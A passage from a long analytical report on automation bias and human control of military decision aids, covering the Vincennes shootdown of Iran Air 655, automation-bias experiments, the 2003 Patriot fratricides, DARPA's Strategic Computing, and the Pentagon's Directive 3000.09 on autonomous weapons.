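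Rogers also had to divide his attention. He was directing two other warships, and he kept his display on the boats, which he regarded as the more immediate danger. One of his ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat center.

Rogers did try to give himself more time. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, and his air warfare officer asked him to do so, but the ship had picked up no radar signals from the supposed fighter and Rogers wanted to wait. Letting the aircraft come from 20 miles to 10 gave him roughly another minute and a half but reduced his margin of safety, since he was running out of room to use his own missiles.

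### A descent that nobody recorded

Two errors did the most to make the crew mistake the airliner for an attacking fighter. The first involved the identification system, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and displays the code that comes back. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The query did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed aimed near the airfield while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code, which appeared briefly and did not return, could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the atmosphere was carrying signals unusually far that day.

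The later error is harder to explain. Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the operator who kept the commanders informed about air contacts began reporting that it was losing height. He repeated this at every gap on the internal voice circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end. The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing steadily, and his screen would have shown this too. Three others supported his report, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was not sure that they had come to believe it independently.

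Fogarty considered several explanations. Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator, once convinced that he was tracking an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. He might also have read out the distance, which really was falling, and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea.

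The inquiry estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. That left little time to investigate but enough to look at a screen. The air warfare officer who advised Rogers had a console directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. The officer instead passed the report on. He testified that he knew the men who had made it and "had no reason to doubt them".

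A strict version of premise 2, that there were too few seconds to check, is therefore false for the fact that was easiest to check. But noise, fear, a gun battle and a shouting colleague took up people's attention during those seconds. Time pressure made them stop checking while they still had time to do it, and counting the available seconds does not show this effect.

### People trusting people

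Premise 3, that people under pressure accept a machine's output, fits the case badly. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft's altitude and civilian code, but the crew believed each other instead. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had relied only on the data from the ship's system, he "might not have engaged". Authority over the weapons was conventional. Rogers had to turn a key to fire, the admiral in command of the task force had agreed, and the crew had the one working Phalanx gun on hold.

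*The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (Elkus, 2015) nevertheless cited the shootdown as a lesson in the risks of automating core decisions. The Navy's record doesn't support that reading. Of the seven steps to a shot, Aegis handled detection and tracking. People identified the aircraft, judged its intent, chose the response and authorized the missiles. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

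The equipment still contributed to the errors. The identification query stayed on the airfield after the aircraft had left, which was a design weakness. Once the crew had decided that the aircraft was an F-14, an operator labeled it as one on the large display, where everyone in command could see it. That display could not show altitude as it changed, so Rogers relied on his crew for it, because he left the small console screens to people better trained to read them. The display also showed the airway as a single line, although it was actually 20 miles wide, and Rogers saw the aircraft's position three or four miles off the center as grounds for suspicion.

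The machine held the right information, but the person who needed it did not take it in, a failure DARPA had described in 1983. After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended putting the vital data on the large display. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A better aid might have saved the airliner, which supports the defenders' case.

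The Navy had reasons to prefer this account. It was investigating its own ship, and blaming tired sailors protected an expensive system. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the affair would damage the controversial Aegis. But the crew of the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. The finding also embarrassed Crowe, who had first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. Crowe was in Washington and under no attack when he repeated the crew's mistake, and having more time did not help him until somebody had read the tapes.

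### Where the minutes went

The *Sides* is the closest comparison. Its captain heard the same report of an F-14 and had about as long to consider it. He judged the aircraft no threat because of the path it would take past his ship, its lack of radar signals, and an F-14's limited ability to attack a ship. Two of his crew thought it was a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. But the aircraft was not heading straight for the *Sides*, and nobody was shooting at the ship. The comparison suggests that a few minutes can be enough for a calm crew, but this crew also had an easier problem, so it's unclear how much their calm helped.

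The officials disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the issue, and thought the crew would have behaved much the same if nobody had said "F-14". The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying toward a ship in battle, and was not answering the ship's warnings, probably because the pilot was too busy with his climb to monitor the distress frequency. Nothing could have proved it harmless in the time available. If Crowe was right, accurate reports would not have saved the aircraft, and the lack of time mattered even more than the errors suggest.

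Rogers lacked time partly because of the range of the weapon he feared, and not because of a race between computers. The Navy had told his ship that an F-14 would have to come within 2 miles to drop ordinary bombs, but Rogers also believed that it could carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles. The airliner flew at about 380 knots, which was nothing new for a jet, and at that speed the extra 11 miles left him about a minute and 45 seconds less to decide.

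Geography also shortened the time to decide. Crowe defended Aegis with the same argument DARPA had used for its aids, that it gave operators more time to gather data and make considered judgments. Aegis did this with long-range radar, but Crowe conceded that the advantage shrinks near an airfield on land, because no machine can alter distance. In the open ocean, the *Vincennes* could have watched an aircraft for much longer. Fogarty added that in the Gulf, the range and speed of the Navy's weapons often exceeded its sensors' ability to evaluate targets.

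In their radio warnings, the crew said the ship was in international waters. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), published by an association that collects the oral histories of American diplomats, places it in Iranian territorial waters, pursuing the gunboats. If that is correct, the crew had less time to decide partly because of the decision to approach the coast, made well before the airliner took off.

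The Navy's rules determined what would happen when the time ran out. The missiles would have stayed on their rails indefinitely without Rogers's consent. But his crew had labeled the aircraft an assumed enemy in its first minute, and Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to treat it as part of the attack "until proved otherwise", so the captain's default was to shoot.

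## Whether people defer to the machine

The crew of the *Vincennes* trusted one another over a machine that had the right altitude. The critics' third premise was that people under pressure make the opposite mistake and accept a machine's output when it is wrong. The critics offered little evidence for this in 1985, but psychologists were already studying how people work with automation, and in the 1990s some tested the premise directly.

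### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In a 1980 paper on airliner flight decks, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry argued that engineers could now automate many of a pilot's tasks and ought to ask which ones they should. Three years later, in "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, but then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person has to handle the hardest cases with less practice than someone who does the job every day.

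Decades of research support the finding that people monitor automation poorly. McDaniel cited Wiener's 1987 review of 45 years of work on vigilance, the sustained attention needed to notice a rare event. McDaniel also cited a 1985 study of commercial aircraft in which Chambers and Nagel concluded that a cockpit would be more reliable if the pilot kept the planning and procedural work instead of only monitoring a fully automatic system.

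McDaniel illustrated the problem with several accidents. The crew of a Boeing 747 on autopilot was so occupied with a failing engine that it ignored other instruments and alarms. The aircraft rolled and fell 30,000 feet before the pilots regained control. A DC-10 ran off the end of a runway in New York after its automatic throttle failed and its crew didn't notice the excess speed.

These findings are about people who fail to notice that something has gone wrong. They don't show that an officer who reads a machine's recommendation will approve it too easily. In the 1990s, psychologists named the wider problem "automation bias", the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The term appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). The critics of Strategic Computing had neither the term nor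 the experiments behind it.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, a ship's computer fails to flag an incoming missile, and the officer overlooks the missile although it is on his radar screen. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. For example, the computer labels an airliner as an attacker, and the officer fires even though his screen shows the aircraft climbing along a commercial route. If he had no evidence against the label, his mistake would not be due to automation bias.

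### Eighty students and a fallible aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research agreement with NASA, describes an experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. In it, 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention, while also pressing the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

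Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and map were always right. The other half had only the gauges and map.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while the students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). When the aid gave wrong instructions, the students followed an average of 3.92 out of six (65 percent), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

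Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The table combines Skitka's averages with some simple subtraction.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

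The experiment compared busy people who had a machine with equally busy people who did not, which is the comparison the defenders of Strategic Computing needed. With the machine, people gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If people responded the same way to a less reliable machine, the advantage would disappear once it failed on about 20 events in 100, compared with 12 in 100 in this experiment.

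Counting every event equally makes more sense for gauges than for weapons, though. Noticing eleven more gauges can make up for missing a few, but an air defense crew can't make up for shooting down an airliner by correctly identifying several bombers. The total score supports the defenders, but the critics were worried about the last two kinds of event, and the unaided students did far better on those.

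The experiment also didn't support Cooper's hope that machines would free people for larger questions. Students with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult.

The participants were students earning course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Trained officers might check more carefully because lives depend on it, or less carefully because they are frightened and being shouted at. The study is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be on a warship. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless said the results should alarm cockpit designers, because neither form of the automated condition came close to the response rate of people using instruments alone.

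### Why they followed a wrong instruction

The students might have looked at the gauges and trusted the computer more, or they might not have looked. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying a plane with two engines. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied.

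This time Skitka found no general bias toward the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students usually chose whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they split about evenly. Some individuals leaned one way or the other. A similar test involving a car's warning system, with 69 students, produced an average of −0.01.

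Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the other instruments, rather than checking them and dismissing what they saw. If so, designers can help by putting contrary evidence next to the recommendation, much as Crowe wanted the *Vincennes*'s vital data on the large display. That wouldn't help much if people saw the evidence and discounted it. But the students in the imaginary cockpit had no joystick to handle and knew exactly how reliable each source was, advantages that an officer judging an unknown aircraft seldom has.

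Not checking an aid's recommendations can also be reasonable. Alberdi (2009) argued that terms like "over-reliance" can hide the causes of these errors and lead organizations to the wrong remedies. If an aid is wrong once in 500 recommendations and each check takes 20 seconds, an officer who checks everything spends almost three hours on checks for each error he catches, and may neglect other threats meanwhile. Checking less often could be a sensible use of his time, but it will look careless once he misses an error.

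### Professional pilots and missile controllers

Experiments suggest that the problem affects professionals as well as students. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerized airliners fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information. The researchers looked for this correlation afterward, and it may mean only that careful pilots also feel responsible.

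*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, provides a closer test for weapons. They were helping design controls for a new version of the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, which an operator could redirect in flight. The Navy foresaw up to 128 missiles in a single strike. If an enemy missile launcher suddenly revealed itself by switching on its radar, the operator would have to decide which missile to send.

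Cummings and Guerlain thought a computer should rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead. They were less sure that it should suggest which of the remaining missiles to use, because the operator might have information the computer lacked. For example, an intelligence agency might have predicted another target nearby, or one missile's communications might be failing.

Cummings and Guerlain tested this with 64 engineering undergraduates, who each had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz. The students chose missiles using printed sketches of the display. One version showed only the data, and the other also marked suggested solutions. Cummings and Guerlain measured how quickly and correctly the students decided. They reported that the suggestions did not necessarily improve performance and that the test revealed a potential for automation bias. The design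 kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum.

The study used students and paper sketches, so its conditions differed from those in a combat center. It is still useful because it tested advice that leaves the choice entirely to the operator, as DARPA said its carrier system did. Even at that low level of automation, the designers had reason to worry that operators would accept a suggestion instead of comparing the missiles themselves.

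In a much larger experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it, and the tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants came from the general public, so the result is weak evidence about how experienced crews behave. It does suggest a brief introduction to a system could make new operators more deferential than no introduction.

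### Pilots who did not trust their computers

McDaniel's paper also contains evidence against the premise. He wrote that pilots had learned from accidents caused by computer errors "not to trust these systems", to check them constantly, and to resist full automation of critical functions. He had no survey to support this, but he worked on fighter cockpits for the Air Force and knew the complaints.

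Others saw similar reluctance. The workshop whose proceedings Taylor and Reising edited devoted a whole session to trust between aircrew and their electronic partners, and the human factors specialists there wanted to know how to build it. In 1994, the designers of these aids apparently thought too little trust was at least as great a problem as too much.

People can also abandon a trustworthy machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. In air defense, a crew that has seen one false alarm might ignore the next warning, which could be fatal if the missile is real.

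These findings can be reconciled with Skitka's because the experiments put people in different situations. In the forecasting experiments, people decided in advance whether to use the algorithm, with nothing else to do. Skitka's students already had the aid, and checking it took attention away from the joystick. They thought it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A pilot can distrust computers in general, and argue against them at a design meeting, but still fail to check one when he is busy with other tasks.

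McDaniel's own examples fit this explanation. The crew of the 747 had plenty of instruments that correctly showed what was happening, but later said they had thought the instruments were failing, so their distrust did not help them.

Experience may help in a more practical way. Bhana (2010) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that experienced airline pilots had developed strategies to avoid becoming complacent about automation. Such habits take years of routine flying to build, and air defense crews have far fewer real engagements to learn from.

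### Remedies that did little

Skitka tested several obvious remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. They used the same sort of simulator and fallible aid as before. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid didn't announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

A second crew member made no significant difference to either error. The copilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, but copilots in a real cockpit would have other work too. Skitka wrote that a companion simulator study also found automation bias in pairs of pilots, although it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

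Students followed fewer wrong instructions when their training explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They still followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training, and they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen didn't help, and neither did telling students in training that they had to check.

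This suggests that a rule requiring operators to check the machine may not protect human judgment. An admiral's staff may also not catch what he overlooks, at least if they all depend on the same screen. The training helped people resist wrong advice, probably because a prompt reminds them to be suspicious, but they get no such reminder when the machine gives no prompt.

Some writers therefore hold designers more responsible. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and that a system's opacity and its failures in unusual situations are problems of design rather than of operators. Skitka's study with an imaginary cockpit partly supports this, since people chose well when the conflicting evidence was in front of them. But the history of the Patriot missile shows that an army can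 also change how people use a weapon without redesigning it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing the three airmen aboard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s and later helped investigate the human side of the shootdowns.

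Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, where there were more aircraft and objects were easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

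In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army was very pleased with the system. It then put less experienced soldiers in the crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that drew on automation research to warn of the dangers, but it had no effect.

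The Tornado was the first aircraft lost in 2003. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules let the crew fire at such missiles in self-defense. According to the British board of inquiry, the computer's criteria for these missiles were very broad, and the returning Tornado's flight path met them. The battery also received no identification signal from the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognizing threats and reacting quickly, and included little on how to spot a false alarm.

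This looks like a commission error, but it may not be a pure one, because the missing signal removed the evidence most likely to contradict the computer. An experienced crew might still have asked whether an anti-radiation missile was likely at that place and time, and whether any friendly aircraft were returning. But a crew with a minute to decide, and orders to protect itself and nearby troops, had little reason to ask unless someone had taught it that the computer could be wrong.

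After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The computer could then choose a target but couldn't fire until a crew returned a launcher to ready.

This arrangement failed in the case of the F-18. Interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were set to fire on ballistic missiles automatically. The first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it switched on its own seeker and detected the F-18 instead.

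The director accepted a false track, but he never decided to shoot at it. He apparently thought he was working under consent, meaning the machine would not fire without his order, when his men had already authorized it to fire. Automation bias explains only part of that mistake. The rest came from a control named "ready", which sounded much less final than what the control did.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he could have had the missile aborted in flight and, in the board's judgment, there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, in a command that expected them to trust the system without question. The board also criticized training that stressed "rote drills" over critical thinking. A Defense Science Board task force likewise reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators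 to trust the software, and it called for more operator involvement.

Hawley had warned the Army eleven years earlier, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the two boards' findings support his main point, that the crews' trust came from an institution and not only from individual psychology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and similarly treats automation bias as a product of users, technical design and organizations together.

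After a Patriot battery shot down the F-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade crews to fire without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. This would have prevented another hasty shot at a friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorization. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practice situations like those of 2003. Hawley reported that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had come to think that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

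Deference weakens a common argument for keeping a person in the loop. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) called a person who must authorize each engagement a "natural fail-safe", because that person can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. An operator who defers to the machine is a poor safeguard against the first wrong shot, but he is still useful because he may prevent later ones once it is obvious that something has gone wrong. In 2003, the firing stopped only after two aircraft had been lost, and it was stopped by people other than the operators.

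### Which 1980s designs invited deference

The experiments and the shootdowns suggest that people are likely to defer to the machine when it is usually right, when checking it competes with urgent work, when they can't see the contrary evidence, and when their training encourages them to accept its output. The three main decision aids from Strategic Computing differed a good deal in these respects.

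| Condition | Pilot's Associate | DARPA's plan for the carrier group | FRESH at Pacific Fleet headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is usually right | Unproven in combat | Unproven in combat | Serious gaps in its data on ships' equipment |
| Checking competes with urgent work | Yes, nearly always | Yes in battle, less so in planning | Rarely |
| Contrary evidence is out of sight | Likely, since the program chose what to display | Partly, though DARPA wanted explanations | Often, but the staff could make inquiries |
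| Training encourages acceptance | Unlikely at first, given the pilots' mistrust | DARPA's plan left this open | No sign of it, and the staff set the thresholds |

FRESH was the least likely to produce deference, because its users had time to check a doubtful answer before a ship sailed.

An admiral's deference to the carrier system would have depended on the situation. When planning next week's operation, he could read the machine's explanations and ask his staff to challenge them. In a battle like the one around the *Vincennes*, he would have had a few minutes to consider the machine's ranked list, and his staff would have been looking at the same list.

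The Pilot's Associate came closest to the conditions in Skitka's simulator. A pilot flying low while a missile radar tracks him has even less attention to spare than a student with a joystick, and the Associate would have selected the evidence on his screen. Pilots' mistrust was the main protection against deference, but it would probably have weakened if the Associate had worked well, because pilots would have had much less reason to check a machine that misidentified a radar once a year than one that did so every week.

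Premise 3 is most plausible for a machine that works nearly all the time, yet the critics doubted that DARPA's machines would work. The expert systems of the 1980s were seldom good enough for people to trust them that much. The Army thought Patriot was good enough, and by 2003 Patriot crews were relying on a mode that the Army had once told them not to use.

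## Whether the program moved weapons toward automatic firing

Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a missile defense system older than DARPA's Strategic Computing program, so the 2003 shootdowns aren't evidence against the program. The critics' fifth premise, that techniques built for advice carry over to weapons that fire automatically, needs other evidence. That premise supports the separate charge that Strategic Computing pushed the military toward automatic firing.

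### Two meanings of "pushed" and a skeptic's reply

People who say the program moved weapons toward automatic firing may mean that engineers used its technology in automatic weapons. They may also mean that its example got officers and officials used to handing decisions to machines, even if no weapon used its code. A skeptic can answer either version by claiming that the faster pace of war would have led to automatic weapons even without DARPA.

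| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology went into the weapons | Contracts, software or engineers linking a DARPA project to the way a particular weapon selects targets | Design histories that trace target selection to other sources |
| The example made delegation seem normal | Officials who cite the program when they loosen control, or crews who accept automatic firing after using its aids | Officials who cite other experience, such as a weapon that worked in battle |
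| Faster war would have produced automation anyway | Automatic weapons that came earlier, or from countries without such a program, and that answered faster threats | Weapons that nobody could automate until DARPA's researchers had done their work, or that engineers automated for reasons other than speed |

More than one of these claims can be true. Suppose a missile maker in 1992 used DARPA vision software that another laboratory would have finished in 1993. DARPA's technology would have gone into the missile, but the program would have brought automatic firing forward by only a year.

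### What left the program

DARPA canceled the land vehicle. The Army built on the Pilot's Associate to develop a helicopter version. FRESH helped a headquarters staff choose ships rather than targets.

The program's best-known success was probably DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which grew out of planning research that DARPA had supported in the 1980s. Military planners used it before the 1991 Gulf War to schedule the ships and aircraft that would carry troops and cargo to Saudi Arabia. It did not help anyone choose targets. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, reportedly thought DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on artificial intelligence.

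None of these four projects appears to have led to a fielded weapon that selects its own targets. If Strategic Computing moved weapons toward automatic firing, it more likely did so through DARPA's work on smart weapons. In Thirsty Saber, a project of the late 1980s and early 1990s, DARPA wanted an unmanned craft that would search for mobile missile launchers, recognize them with its own sensors and attack them. The craft needed machine vision, which Strategic Computing was also trying to develop, so it is plausible that Thirsty Saber used some of that work. But the military never fielded Thirsty Saber, and its need for machine vision doesn't prove that it used Strategic Computing's software. DARPA was also interested in such weapons before Strategic Computing began. Its Assault Breaker project, which started in 1978, tested missiles that would release small munitions able to home in on tanks.

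The program's general-purpose hardware is harder to trace. Some of the chips and computer designs that DARPA paid for may well have ended up in weapons, but they could equally have ended up in hospital scanners. Their use in a weapon would do little to support the charge that the program moved weapons toward automatic firing unless they helped the weapon pick its target.

The historical record also has gaps. DARPA promised Roland and Shiman unfettered access to its files, but they never got it. They found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees than at the agency. They seldom suspected that anyone was hiding anything, but weapons work is often secret, so a connection could exist without appearing in their history. But most veterans of the program thought it had made a historic contribution to computing and wanted the historians to record it, so they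 would have had good reason to mention a successful weapon if secrecy rules allowed it.

### The example it set

The strongest evidence that the program made delegation seem normal comes from the associate systems, which often acted on permission pilots gave before a flight. Engineers and aircrew who spent years on such systems may have come to see advance permission as an ordinary way to share work with a computer, although the pilots' mistrust made this less likely.

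Use in combat may also make delegation normal. The Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode after using it in the Gulf War. Its apparent success there probably persuaded more officers than a research program that ended without producing the promised machine intelligence.

Officials who favor autonomous weapons today look to precedents other than Strategic Computing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that he named the project to create it after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army in 1415. The command's leaders want it to begin operating by October 2027, and they define its mission partly as winning "the cost exchange" with cheap unmanned weapons. Officials citing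 Strategic Computing would support the view that it set the example, but Hegseth cited Agincourt instead. His 2026 speech is weak evidence, however, about what influenced officers in 1990.

### Reasons other than speed

The claim that automation would have come anyway has better support. The Navy had Phalanx and Aegis at sea before DARPA issued its plan, and other countries built automatic weapons too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. The Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's current definition of an autonomous weapon.

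Harpy could find a target without an expert system because an active radar gives away its position by transmitting. Like Phalanx, it automated a choice that designers could reduce to a few measurements. The start of automatic firing did not depend on the success of DARPA's harder research on interpreting an enemy's behavior.

Harpy also shows that the skeptic's explanation is incomplete. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, but a drone that flies around looking for radars doesn't have to react that quickly, so its makers had other reasons to leave out the operator.

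One such reason is that an enemy can jam the radio link. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming prevents radio control, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. If its designers had required an operator's consent for each attack, the enemy could have stopped every attack by jamming the link.

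Large numbers of cheap drones give militaries another reason to automate. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each drone finds a target at the same moment, and the operator needs a minute to study each target. The last drone waits 20 minutes for a decision. The military could add operators, but if it bought cheap drones to save money, it may prefer to automate the decision.

Strategic Computing may have hastened some of this work, but there is little evidence that it had a large effect. Automatic weapons would very probably have spread without it, for reasons including speed, jamming and cost.

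### The rule on human judgment

On 21 November 2012, the Department of Defense issued a policy specifically for these weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It issued a longer version with the same number and title in January 2023. The central requirement in both is that designers leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

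The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and that the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The rule therefore lets a single decision cover attacks on targets nobody has yet seen, which McDaniel's stricter reading would have forbidden.

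The directive does contain more specific safeguards, some of which address problems from the 1980s and from Patriot. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input. This limits how long one act of consent can last, though the commander sets the limit. The controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. In 2003, the Patriot director did not understand this about the "ready" command. Developers must also test whether people can rapidly reprogram weapons that use AI, which was the problem in DARPA's story of the confused radar.

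The Pentagon sorts weapons by what the operator does:

| Pentagon category | The operator's part | Closest arrangement in this report | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | Consent | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, and can then stop it | Advance permission with a veto | Yes, except mainly for defending bases, ships and vehicles by attacking materiel |
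| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Advance permission | Yes, except for certain nonlethal weapons |

Where the extra review applies, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The exception for defense covers work like that of Phalanx and Patriot, where an attack may leave no time for any other response. Such weapons must still be tested and allow appropriate human judgment, but the Patriot shootdowns involved this category of weapon.

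Even a "semi-autonomous" weapon can leave much of the targeting to the machine. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. Scouts saw the formation 20 minutes earlier, and its tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The commander selected the group, but it's unclear whether that selection still covers a lone tank hiding a mile away, or whether the drones can identify it as part of the same formation.

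Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to guide reviews, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon and did not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

The directive may undergo larger changes. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer version may already have replaced the 2023 text.

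Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee had voted in June to write the human judgment requirement and the review process into law. The committee's draft would also require ways for people to intervene and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and neither version had become law when Liang wrote.

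### When an aid is not a weapon

The directive covers weapons that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank the ones selected. It classes these weapons as semi-autonomous as long as the operator controls the selection. It does not cover autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

Whether the directive covers a program can therefore depend on where it is installed. Suppose a program analyzes drone video and marks vehicles that look like missile launchers. If engineers build it into a missile battery, the directive's rules on testing, training and controls apply. If they install it at a headquarters, where an officer reads its list and telephones the battery, the Pentagon can treat it as an information system outside the directive. In both cases, the laws of war apply to the officer, and the program may influence the officer to the same degree.

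DARPA's system for the carrier group would have raised this problem because it would have influenced lethal decisions without being a weapon. Companies now propose similar systems that use newer AI. Just Security describes plans for AI "agents" that would combine incoming data and offer commanders courses of action, and says it is unclear where these agents would fit in the Pentagon's definitions.

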